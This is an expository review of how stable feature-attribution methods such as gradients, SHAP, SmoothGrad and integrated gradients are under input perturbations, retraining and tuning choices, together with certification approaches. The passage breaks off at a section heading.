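Ghorbani and colleagues tested three methods, including the gradient and integrated gradients, on 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. Randomly changing each pixel by 8 brightness levels left less than 30 per cent overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after. The overall shape of the maps did not change much. Because this measure counts a shift of one pixel as a complete miss, the maps might have looked more alike to a person than the low overlap implies. Changes that the researchers searched for, rather than made at random, altered the attributions far more, though integrated gradients was the most resistant of the three methods.

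Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared the stability of seven attribution methods. In one example, a network gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 and a nearly identical copy 0.7307, yet the two gradient maps looked very different. LIME and SHAP gave stable attributions for a linear classifier but unstable ones for a small neural network, and overall they were less stable than the gradient-based methods. Some of that difference may be sampling noise, which is magnified when the change in attribution is divided by the tiny distance between inputs.

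Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that hardly visible changes to an input could turn its attribution map into an arbitrary picture while the network's output stayed roughly constant. They also used the network's geometry to derive an upper bound on how much an explanation can change.

### Should the attribution have stayed the same?

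All of these tests count a changed attribution as a failure, but in the sine example the slopes of 11 and −9 are both correct. Ghorbani and colleagues concede in their discussion that the gradient is correct both before and after the change, and that the network is fragile rather than the gradient. If a model responds differently to two nearly identical inputs, a faithful attribution has to differ as well.

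Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. An engineer debugging a model may want to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs the features that the model uses consistently, so the explanation should be even more stable than the model. This is reasonable, but such an explanation leaves out things that the model does depend on. For example, if a function oscillates around a straight line, averaging its slope over a wide enough range gives almost exactly the slope of the line, which differs from the function's own slope at nearly every point.

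Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to remove the model's share of the blame by changing which inputs count as similar. With $F_y$ for the logit of the predicted class, an input $\tilde x$ is similar to $x$ only if

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

Output similarity-based robustness (OSR) is the average Euclidean distance between the attribution of $x$ and the attributions of inputs similar to $x$. A lower score is better.

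They show why the extra condition matters by adding noise to an image. With uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies, and with 0.06 it misclassified 85 per cent. With Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, it classified only about 25 of 1,000 copies correctly. Any test that adds such noise without checking the output therefore compares explanations of different decisions. This does not undermine the earlier findings, because Ghorbani and colleagues required the label to stay the same and the two mastiff probabilities differed by 0.0001.

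To find similar inputs, Kiourti and colleagues train a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images from random numbers and a second network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The real images are about 1,500 copies of the image under study, so each image studied needs its own generator. Extra terms in the training objective involve the logit and keep the predicted class the same. Training takes about 46 seconds for a small photograph and three minutes for an X-ray.

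The experiments covered handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and chest X-rays. Each dataset had one good model, with an accuracy between 84 and 99 per cent, and one poor model, whose training stopped after one or two passes through the data. An older sensitivity measure, which compares an input with nearby training examples of the same class, ranked the attribution methods differently for the good and the poor model. On CIFAR-10, for example, integrated gradients came last for the good model and fourth for the poor one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both models on every dataset. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, came second for robustness but had the lowest faithfulness score.

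The metric leaves many choices open. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately set $\delta$ high to catch as many similar images as possible, and their example images allow a logit gap of 5. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 5 lowers a probability of 99 per cent to about 40, so it is hard to say that the model treats two such images alike. The generator's training also does not enforce the distance limit $\rho$. As printed, the formula for the logit term penalises images whose logit is close to the original's and does not penalise drops larger than $\delta$, which is roughly the reverse of the definition.

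The consistent ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks, because OSR apparently compares attributions without rescaling them. A method whose attributions are ten times smaller would then score ten times better. If each method's attributions keep their typical scale from one model to the next, scale alone could produce the same ranking every time.

Even with a better generator, two inputs could still have the same output for different reasons. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ returns 1.001 at both (1.001, 1) and (1, 1.001), but its gradient is (1, 0) at the first input and (0, 1) at the second, because the output depends on a different feature at each. OSR would penalize the gradient for this change, although the gradient is correct at both inputs. Requiring similar outputs therefore excludes the clearest cases in which the model's behavior changes between inputs, but not all of them.

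Kiourti and colleagues want a score for the method that does not depend on the model. Such a score probably doesn't exist, because the gradient is perfectly stable for the loan rule and highly unstable for the sine function. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues the same point from the way attributions drift during training.

### Rewording a text

Text can't be changed by a tiny amount, as a pixel's brightness can, so researchers usually reword a passage or repeat part of it and assume that the meaning stays the same. The model may still process the new version differently. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a Gemini model labelled job tasks as exposed to automation or not. Another model then reworded the instructions in three ways without changing the criteria, and 88.7, 87.0 and 84.3 per cent of the labels for 1,000 tasks matched the originals. *Repeated-Token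 Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reworded a counting instruction for a small Llama model, which answered 14, 8 or the correct 10 depending on the wording. Because the answer changed, an attribution that stayed the same across those wordings would be hard to believe.

Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, applied SHAP to three language models that classify reviews as positive or negative. They replaced each word, with 20 per cent probability, with a synonym from a dictionary database, and measured stability by the cosine similarity of SHAP values. The similarity fell in all twelve combinations of model, dataset and split. For the BERT model on short film reviews, it fell from 0.1097 to 0.0945 (p = 0.021).

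But the score averages the similarity between explanations of different reviews with the same label, first among the originals and then among the reworded texts. It never compares a review with its own reworded version. The fall therefore means that explanations of different reviews, which had very little in common to begin with, were slightly less similar after the rewording. We can't tell from it whether the explanation of any one review changed, let alone whether the model or SHAP was responsible.

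Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) made the more direct comparison in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. They turned active sentences into passive ones, matched the corresponding words and correlated the two attribution rankings. Their own method, which adds a curvature term to the attribution, was more stable than the alternatives. However, their test, as defined, does not require the model's prediction to stay the same, so a low correlation could come from an unstable attribution method or from a change in the model's behavior.

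Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, gave GPT-2, an early language model, questions with supporting passages. They then duplicated, paraphrased or reordered the material, and scored explanations only when the output had not changed. They argue that any change in the attribution under this condition comes from the explanation method. Their own method, RISE, credits each passage only with information about the output that the rest of the context does not supply.

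| Method (20 examples) | Rank correlation (higher = more stable) | Top-5 overlap | Splitting of credit among duplicates (lower = better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Removing parts of the context | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

RISE has the least stable rankings. Sengupta and colleagues defend this as the intended result of moving credit away from repeated passages, and say that RISE splits credit less than the other methods. But their own figures show that attention weights split it even less. In a second test with 30 examples of overlapping passages, RISE and removing one passage at a time got identical scores.

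When an attribution changes but the output doesn't, the explainer isn't always entirely at fault. Suppose one passage contains the answer, and the model fails without it. Scoring each passage by the effect of removing it gives this one full credit. If an exact copy is added, removing either copy makes no difference, so each gets zero, while the Shapley value gives each a half. The output is the same, but the model no longer depends on any particular copy. Sengupta and colleagues prove that RISE also gives both copies zero, even though they are the only passages containing the answer.

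Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) report the largest drop in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*. They trained a network to identify which user turns in a conversation with a language model, and which words within those turns, had led the model to an unsafe answer. The correct labels came from replacing a turn or phrase with something neutral, replaying the conversation, and checking whether the answer became safer. They then paraphrased every user turn, left the model's replies and the labels unchanged, and ran the network again.

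The attributor's F1 score for turns, which combines precision and recall, fell from 61.9 to 46.9, a loss of 15 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.9 to 21.5). A general shift in scores could have caused some of this loss, because a fixed cut-off decides which turns count as marked. But the order of the turns changed too, with an average rank correlation of only 0.419 between their scores before and after.

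The F1 score for words within turns fell much less, from 91.4 to 88.0. Subramanian and colleagues take this to mean that the attributor still finds the right words once it has the right turn. But the score could stay high even if the attributor didn't pick out the right words. In a related subset of the conversations, 82 per cent of the characters that counted were labelled as evidence, so marking every character would score about 90.

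Paraphrasing the turns changed the attributor's scores, but nobody ran the language model on the paraphrases, so we don't know whether its replies would have changed too. The labels record which turns mattered in the original wording. A paraphrase might have made a different turn decisive, in which case some of the 15 points would reflect outdated labels rather than mistakes by the attributor. Separating the two would require running the model on the paraphrased conversations and repeating the replacement test there.

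## Does an attribution survive retraining?

Lenders retrain their models when new data arrive, and even a second training run on the same data can end with different weights. The loan form with two fields that always contain the same income shows what this can do to an attribution. Suppose the score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the applicant has 38 in both fields, and the average applicant has 40. SHAP, filling in missing features marginally, gives:

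| Weights | Her score | Attribution to field 1 | Attribution to field 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 38 | −2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 38 | 0 | −2 |
| (½, ½) | 38 | −1 | −1 |

All three models make the same errors on any dataset in which the two income fields agree, so we can't use such data to choose between them, however much we have. We would need an applicant whose income differs between the two fields.

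The data leave the choice of weights open, so it depends on details of the training procedure. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, starts from random weights and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that reduces the error. Here the error depends only on $w_1 + w_2$, so both weights always move by the same amount, and the difference between them keeps its random initial value. Training that starts from (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), while training that starts from (−0.1, 0.3) ends at (0.3, 0.7), which ranks the other field first. Adding a small penalty on the squared weights would remove the dependence on the start, because (½, ½) has the smallest sum of squares. A penalty on absolute values would not, because all three models in the table have the same sum of absolute values.

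The Rashomon set is the set of models that perform about equally well on a task. It is named after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$ and $f^*$ is the best model, the set contains every $f$ with $L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon$, for a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$.

Real features are rarely identical, but strong correlation has a similar effect. If two features have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, moving an amount $a$ of weight from one to the other in the best linear model raises the mean squared error by $2a^2(1-\rho)$. For a shift of 0.3, the increase is 0.18 if the features are uncorrelated and 0.0036 if their correlation is 0.98. More data can eventually make the smaller increase detectable, but an error tolerance that rules out the shift for uncorrelated features may easily allow it for strongly correlated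 ones.

### The impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a theorem about rankings of features by their overall importance, typically the average absolute SHAP value over many inputs. Write $\varphi_j(f)$ for the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$. They define three properties:

- A ranking is **faithful** to $f$ if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
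- It is **stable** if the same ranking applies to every model.
- It is **complete** if it puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties. (The completeness of integrated gradients is a different property, about attributions adding up.)

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models order some pair of features in opposite ways. Suppose $f$ gives more importance to $j$ than to $k$, and $f'$ gives more to $k$. A complete ranking must place one above the other. If it places $j$ above $k$, a stable ranking keeps that order for $f'$ and is therefore unfaithful to $f'$. Placing $k$ above $j$ makes it unfaithful to $f$ for the same reason.

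This proof doesn't depend on trees, SHAP or correlation, and it works just as well for attributions of a single output. It is also close to a restatement of its assumption, since one fixed ranking cannot match two models with conflicting rankings. Caraker and colleagues concede this in an appendix that compares their result with Arrow's theorem on voting. The more interesting question is when such models exist.

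Their general argument relies on symmetry. Suppose two features are interchangeable in the data, and the class of models allows their roles to be swapped. Swapping them in a model that relies more on $j$ then gives an equally accurate model that relies more on $k$, just as (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). If training is random and treats the two features alike, each ranking is equally likely, so any fixed ranking is wrong for half of the models. A model like (½, ½) is an exception because the swap leaves it unchanged. A training procedure that always returned this model would produce a stable tie. Caraker and colleagues argue, informally by their own description, that random training almost never produces exact ties.

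For tree models, Caraker and colleagues also estimate how unequally importance is divided between correlated features. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors left by earlier trees, so the feature that the first tree picks absorbs most of the signal it shares with the others. Under simplifying assumptions, its importance exceeds that of a correlated feature by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, or about 5.3 at a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$. The measured factors at that correlation were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth, and Caraker and colleagues call the formula an order-of-magnitude prediction. In a random forest, which averages independently trained trees, the factor approaches 1. They have no formula for neural networks, but the theorem applies to them whenever different training runs favour different features of a correlated pair.

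### How often the order flips

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. Each tree used a random 80 per cent of the rows and features. They looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 and counted a pair as unstable if more than 10 per cent of the models ranked the two features in the less common order. They found at least one unstable pair in 52 datasets (68 per cent).

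The 68 per cent figure counts a dataset as unstable if it has even one unstable pair of features. Datasets with more features have more pairs, and the share of unstable datasets rose from 35 per cent below 20 features to 93 per cent above. Caraker and colleagues consider 68 per cent a conservative lower bound, since a test with 20 models often fails to detect a pair that is only just unstable. But the test can also count a stable pair as unstable, and this is more likely to happen at least once in a dataset with more pairs. They calculate that a pair whose true minority share is 5 per cent crosses the threshold 7.5 per cent of the time. With 20 such pairs, all independent, at least one would cross it about four times in five.

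Correlation alone doesn't make a pair of features unstable. In a dataset of breast tumours, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance swapped places in 48 per cent of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2 per cent. In a dataset of real loans, a pair with a correlation of 0.86 showed no instability.

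A simulation of 10,000 loan applications better reflects what an individual applicant would experience. The models used five correlated income features, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated ones. For 43 per cent of 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given for rejection would have depended on which of 25 retrained models the lender used.

### Neural networks and a language model

Attributions were less stable for neural networks than for boosted trees in the same experiments. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 small networks on the breast tumour data and found that 87 per cent of feature pairs (380 of 435) were unstable, compared with 37 per cent for boosted trees. To see how much of this instability came from SHAP's sampling noise, they explained a single network 20 times with different background samples. With 50 background rows, 11 per cent of pairs were unstable, and with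 200 rows, 4 per cent were, so sampling noise explains little of the 87 per cent.

Some of this instability may come from the test data, because each training run also split the data differently and so computed importance scores on different patients. For boosted trees, fixing the test set reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102, and the figure for networks may be inflated in the same way. Correlation between features can't explain all of the instability either. By Caraker and colleagues' grouping, about 69 per cent of the pairs in this dataset consist of features from the same correlated group, so at least 18 per cent of all pairs were unstable even though their features were in different groups.

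They also trained a language model, DistilBERT, five times to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They measured importance by attention, the weight the network gives to each token (a word or part of a word) when it processes the others. The order of importance was unstable for 14.5 per cent of adjacent token pairs, including "not" and "bad". Training for three passes through the data instead of one gave the same percentage.

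Caraker and colleagues call this result preliminary, and it does not extend the theorem. Attention weights are not SHAP values, and with only five models, one that differs from the rest is enough to exceed the 10 per cent threshold. When they added random noise to the base model's attention weights, 88 per cent of pairs became unstable. They take this to represent the full Rashomon set, but noisy copies belong to that set only if they still perform about as well as the base model, and the experiment measured only their attention, not their performance.

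### Why another study found perfect agreement

Thackshanaramana (2026) reaches an apparently opposite conclusion in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, that retraining hardly matters but the type of model does. The study covered 24 datasets and five models: three kinds of boosted trees, a random forest and logistic regression, a linear model. It compared the models' SHAP feature rankings for each input that all five labelled the same way, about 68 per cent of the test data. Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4 per cent had a rank correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression.

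The disagreement often involved the features a reader would notice, with the two models having different top three features in 76.8 per cent of comparisons. Among 200 people whom boosted trees and logistic regression put in the same income class, the top three differed for 199. The trees mostly relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age.

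These models are less alike than the three in the equal-fields example. Two models count as equivalent here if they give the same label, even if one gives it a probability of 51 per cent and the other 99 per cent. Tree models can also represent interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another, whereas a linear model's SHAP value for a feature depends on that feature alone. So some of the disagreement is between models that compute different functions but give the same label. Some may also come from the background, because Thackshanaramana used one version of SHAP for trees and another for logistic regression, and the two can fill in missing features differently.

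The apparent conflict comes from a second experiment, on 20 datasets with a fixed split between training and test data. Attributions from two boosted-tree models that differed only in their random seed had a rank correlation of 1.000, with no variation. The correlation between attributions from boosted trees and logistic regression averaged 0.369. Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model accounts for the entire gap.

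But the two boosted-tree models were almost certainly the same model. Thackshanaramana used the default settings of XGBoost, a software library for boosted trees. With these settings, XGBoost builds every tree from all rows and features, and Caraker and colleagues found that it is then deterministic, with 50 different seeds producing identical rankings. In their own survey, they sampled rows and features at random, so the seed mattered. The perfect correlation therefore doesn't show whether attributions survive retraining on new data or with random sampling.

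The two papers also measure different things. With $n$ features, swapping two neighbours in a ranking lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to

$$1 - \frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which is 0.998 for 20 features. A pair whose order is a coin flip would count as maximally unstable for Caraker and colleagues and barely register in Thackshanaramana's measure. Both effects can appear in the same data. When Caraker and colleagues trained boosted trees to classify newsgroup posts, the word rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.905, yet the most important word was unstable in 60 per cent of the posts.

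Neural networks don't fit the claim that the type of model determines the explanation. Thackshanaramana compared them with trees and linear models in a further experiment:

| Comparison | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
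| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Attributions from two neural networks agreed only slightly more than those from a neural network and a tree model. Thackshanaramana attributes this to random initialisation and training order, and acknowledges it as a limitation of the theory. Both papers suggest that retraining a neural network can considerably change the ranking of features.

### Tuning choices that select the explanation

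Fixing every random seed would make training repeatable, but someone still has to choose the settings. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) isolates the effect of one setting, the strength of the penalty on large weights. The models were logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. The explanation is the main product in this task, because researchers would read the 50 most important genes as a biological finding. The random seed plays no part, because this kind of model has exactly one best solution for given data and a given penalty.

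Bensmail fitted 10,000 models, using 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 splits of the data. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 splits when the penalty was strong and in none when it was weak. CCK was in the top 50 in 2 splits when the penalty was strong and in 87 when it was weak.

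Researchers often try a range of penalties and average the resulting explanations. Bensmail simulated 350 researchers who did this with ranges centred on different penalty strengths. The centre of the range largely predicted which single model the averaged list would resemble most (rank correlation 0.92). In one comparison, each simulated researcher applied two ranges with distant centres to the same data. The ranges' average accuracies differed by 0.06 percentage points, but after excluding the genes that all models rank highly, each researcher's two lists of ten candidates for further study shared only 2.4 genes on average.

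This problem is more systematic than random variation, because the explanation changes in a predictable direction with a choice that a paper might mention only as a tuning detail. Correlated genes are a plausible cause. In a synthetic test, duplicating one informative signal was enough to produce multiple explanations, and compressing the real genes into uncorrelated components reduced the explanations to a single group. Bensmail doesn't treat this as proof, since the compression also discards much of the data.

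In the same study, most SHAP explanations of deep networks that differed only in their random seed pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.857. But in 79 of the 100 splits, a few networks (three of the 100 on average) had roughly reversed attributions, although they were about as accurate as the rest. These networks may still have predicted the same classes as the others, because adding the same term to both logits changes a logit's attributions without changing any probability.

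### Averaging over models

If individual models disagree, one remedy is to train several and average their attributions. Caraker and colleagues call their version DASH, for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. It takes the mean importance of each feature over $M$ independently trained models:

$$\bar\varphi_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\varphi_j(f_i)$$

The number of models needed depends on how far apart two features are. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference in importance between them and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. Averaging over $M$ models shrinks the standard deviation to $\sigma/\sqrt M$. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, the average puts the features in the wrong order with probability $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Keeping this below 5 per cent requires

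$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

A pair with $\Delta/\sigma = 0.5$ needs 11 models. The two measures of tumour size, with a ratio of about 0.15, need about 120. Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio from five trial models, although five models give only a rough estimate for the closest pairs.

If two features are equally important, $\Delta$ is zero and no number of models is enough to rank them reliably. The method should then report a tie, giving up completeness to gain stability. Averages over finitely many models are rarely identical, so the method needs a rule for declaring ties. Caraker and colleagues declare a tie when the observed difference is less than 1.96 times its standard error. Bensmail describes a related approach by Laberge and colleagues (2023), who keep only the orderings on which all sufficiently good models agree.

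Averaging over 25 models reduced the share of flipped pairs from 18.7 to 3.7 per cent on synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9. For the two measures of tumour size, the flip rate fell by a smaller proportion, from 44.8 per cent with one model to 29.8 per cent with 25. Caraker and colleagues report no flips with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so presumably every average contained the same models and could not change. Their formula predicts a flip rate of about 14 per cent for new sets of 50.

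### Whose explanation is the average?

An attribution averaged over many training runs can be stable and still misdescribe the model that made the decision. Suppose the lender deploys the model with weights (1, 0), which ignores the second income field, while the average attribution is −1 for each field. If the applicant corrects a mistake in the second field, her score doesn't change, even though the explanation assigned that field half of the total attribution.

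Caraker and colleagues accept that an explanation can aim to show either what a particular model learned or what models trained in this way tend to learn. Averaging serves the second goal. They point out that a fixed model gives a reproducible ranking, so the instability appears only when somebody retrains the model or compares it with another. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend showing its own SHAP values, with a warning, alongside the average.

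Their advice on loans is harder to accept. If income and the ratio of debt to income swap ranks between training runs, they suggest that the lender name both as joint reasons for a refusal. That describes the training procedure fairly, but only one model refused the applicant, and it may have relied almost entirely on one of the two features. If so, naming both would misinform her about the decision, and stability across models the lender never used seems a poor reason to do that.

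Conditional filling can also make attributions stable, but only by crediting features that the model may ignore, as it did with the tax field. In the equal-fields example, it gives each field −1 for all three models. More generally, two models that agree on every input that can occur must have identical conditional Shapley values, because these values depend only on the models' outputs for those inputs. Caraker and colleagues argue that conditional filling doesn't help when correlated features have equal effects. But their theorem requires a model with unequal conditional attributions, which is impossible when the features are exactly equal, and their experiment used the interventional (marginal) mode of the SHAP software.

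Bensmail's results suggest that an averaged attribution may not describe any of the models behind it. In the tumour study, the averaged list of 50 genes shared 41 with the list from the closest model, but the researcher would usually not have picked that model. Bensmail also reconstructed a published study of resistance to radiation therapy and refitted its model on 20 resamples of 915 tumours. Any two refits shared about nine of their top 50 genes. The closest refit's list contained only 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged list, and no gene appeared in all 20 lists. Two refits explained on the same 40 patients disagreed just as much, so differences between patients were not the reason.

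One way to meet the objection is to deploy the average of the models. Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values are all linear in the model, so if the background stays fixed, the average of several models' attributions is exactly the attribution of the model that averages their logits. Averaging (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (½, ½), a model that depends on both fields equally. This equivalence holds only for signed attributions on their original scale. DASH averages absolute values, and Bensmail's simulated researchers rescaled each explanation before averaging, so neither average would exactly describe the combined model. A lender that deployed the average would have to run all its models for every decision. It would also have to state which training runs and settings went into the average, because a different selection could give a different model with a different explanation.

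## Can a stable attribution be guaranteed, and is it still faithful?

Averaging over several trained models can steady an attribution, and so can averaging over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does with the gradient. With Gaussian noise $\eta$ of standard deviation $\sigma$, it estimates

$$\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla f(x+\eta)\bigr]$$

Take the function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, whose slope swings between −9 and 11. Averaging a cosine over Gaussian noise shrinks it by a known factor, so the smoothed slope is

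$$1 + 10\,e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}\cos(1000x)$$

For $\sigma = 0.005$, the exponential is about 0.000004, and the smoothed slope stays within 0.00004 of 1 at every input. Smoothing works only when the noise is wide compared with the ripple; with $\sigma = 0.001$, the smoothed slope still ranges from −5.1 to 7.1.

These figures are for the exact average, which software can only estimate. At $\sigma = 0.005$ the slopes of the individual copies have a standard deviation of about 7, so the mean of 50 copies, a common setting, has a standard error of about 1. Two runs could easily return 0 and 2. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 copies.

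### Which function does the smoothed slope describe?

The average of the slopes is also the slope of the average, $f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+\eta)]$. SmoothGrad therefore estimates the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, as Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) note in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. In the sine example that smoothed version is practically the straight line $x$. Whether its slope is a good description of the real function depends on how large a change one has in mind. Starting from $x = 0$:

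| Increase in $x$ | Actual rise in output | Rise predicted by the raw slope, 11 | Rise predicted by the smoothed slope, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.0094 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The smoothed slope is badly wrong about tiny changes, which the raw slope gets right. But it is right about large changes, where the raw slope is badly wrong, so it seems wrong to call the smoothed slope simply unfaithful.

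Smoothing doesn't always work this well, though. The earlier network $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$ goes flat at $x = 1$. Just past that point, at $x = 1.001$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, the smoothed slope is about 0.5, because about half of the noisy copies land where the slope is 1. But increasing $x$ doesn't change the output, and decreasing $x$ lowers it at nearly twice the predicted rate.

### Certifying the pixels of an attribution map

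A certificate is a proof that a stated result will not change under any variation up to a stated size. Randomised smoothing, a technique that researchers first developed for classifiers, gives such proofs without looking inside the network. Take any yes-or-no question about a noisy copy of an image, and let $p$ be the probability that the answer is yes. Shifting the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap. The overlap limits how far the probability can fall:

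$$p_{\text{new}} \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. "Yes" therefore remains the majority answer for every shift shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, apply randomized smoothing to each pixel of an attribution map. For each of 100 noisy copies of the image, they label the top $K$ per cent of pixels important and the rest unimportant, which makes the map a two-class segmentation. A pixel's label is certified if a statistical test shows, at 99.9 per cent confidence, that the pixel would have that label in more than 75 per cent of all possible noisy copies. Otherwise the method abstains. With $\sigma = 0.15$, the certified radius is $0.15 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.75) \approx 0.10$.

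That radius is small because it limits the Euclidean length of the change to the whole image, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the values run from 0 to 1 and all change by the same amount, each can change by at most 0.1/√150,528, which is less than a tenth of one brightness level. The random changes of 8 levels per pixel in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments were more than a hundred times longer. The certificate also covers only the majority vote over noisy copies. The map that an ordinary attribution method computes for the original image has no guarantee and can disagree with the vote.

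Anani and colleagues certified twelve attribution methods on five image classifiers, using 100 images. When they computed attributions at the level of input pixels, they could certify almost no pixels for the gradient or integrated gradients. The most robust methods were layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network by fixed rules. RISE, an image method unrelated to the text method of the same name, covers random parts of the image and records the effect.

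Anani and colleagues also tested whether the certified pixels were in the right place by joining four images of different classes into a grid. They measured what share of the pixels certified as important lay in the image of the class they were explaining. At the input level, the plain gradient did very well on this test, although it had hardly any certified pixels. At the final layer, gradient maps for ResNet-18 were almost constant, grid-like patterns that certified extremely well but located the right image no better than chance. A deletion test would not have revealed this failure, because removing the pixels in the grid pattern made the network's confidence drop steeply. They think the pattern of deleted pixels itself disrupted the network.

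The share of certified pixels can also mislead because it includes pixels certified as unimportant. Suppose a method ranked the pixels at random for every noisy copy, and $K$ is 5. Each pixel would be unimportant in 95 per cent of copies, above the threshold of 75 per cent. With enough copies, the whole map would be certified even though it contained no information. This happens for any $K$ below 25, so high certification rates at small $K$ deserve little weight on their own.

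### Certifying that a prediction survives

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) certify the stability of the model's prediction rather than of the attribution scores. They keep the top 25 per cent of features, mask the rest, and test whether the prediction stays the same when some of the masked features are restored. In one example, a network still recognised a loggerhead turtle from the patches that LIME had selected, but adding three more patches changed its prediction to "coral reef".

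The stability rate $s_r$ is the share of all possible additions of up to $r$ features that leave the prediction unchanged. Testing every addition is infeasible, so Jin and colleagues draw $N$ of them at random and use the share that leaves the prediction unchanged, $\hat s_r$, as an estimate. Each draw counts as a one or a zero, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of independent ones and zeros strays from its true value:

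$$P\bigl(|\hat s_r - s_r| > \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability $q$ and solving for $N$ gives

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/q)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

An error of 0.1 at 90 per cent confidence requires $\ln 20 / 0.02$, or about 150, runs of the model. This number doesn't depend on the number of features or the size of the network. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 15,000 runs.

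This certificate holds for the original model. An earlier method, MuS, certifies that adding up to $r$ features can't change the prediction, but only for a smoothed model that averages its predictions over randomly masked inputs. If each feature survives the masking with probability $\lambda$, adding one feature affects only a share $\lambda$ of the masked inputs, so it can move each class probability by at most $\lambda$. The gap between the top two classes then shrinks by at most $2\lambda$ per added feature, and the certified number of features is the gap divided by $2\lambda$. Since the gap can't exceed 1, certifying even two features requires $\lambda \le 0.25$, and a model that receives only a quarter of each image is much less accurate.

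Jin and colleagues tested five ways of selecting features, including a random one, on 2,000 images and 10,653 tweets. For the image models, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, ahead of integrated gradients. Every attribution method beat random selection on these models. For the language model RoBERTa, the methods were harder to tell apart.

A stability rate is an average, so it can be high even if one particular addition always changes the prediction. Each image had 196 patches, of which 49 were in the explanation and 147 were masked. If restoring one particular masked patch always flips the prediction, the stability rate can still be 98.6 per cent, because only about 1.4 per cent of the additions of up to two patches include that patch. The definition also compares the prediction after the addition with the prediction from the selected features alone, not with the prediction for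 the full image. If the network predicts "coral reef" from the selected patches, they could therefore be a very stable explanation of "turtle", provided that the prediction remains "coral reef" as patches are added. An empty selection might also have a high stability rate for the same reason.

### Steadier integrated gradients

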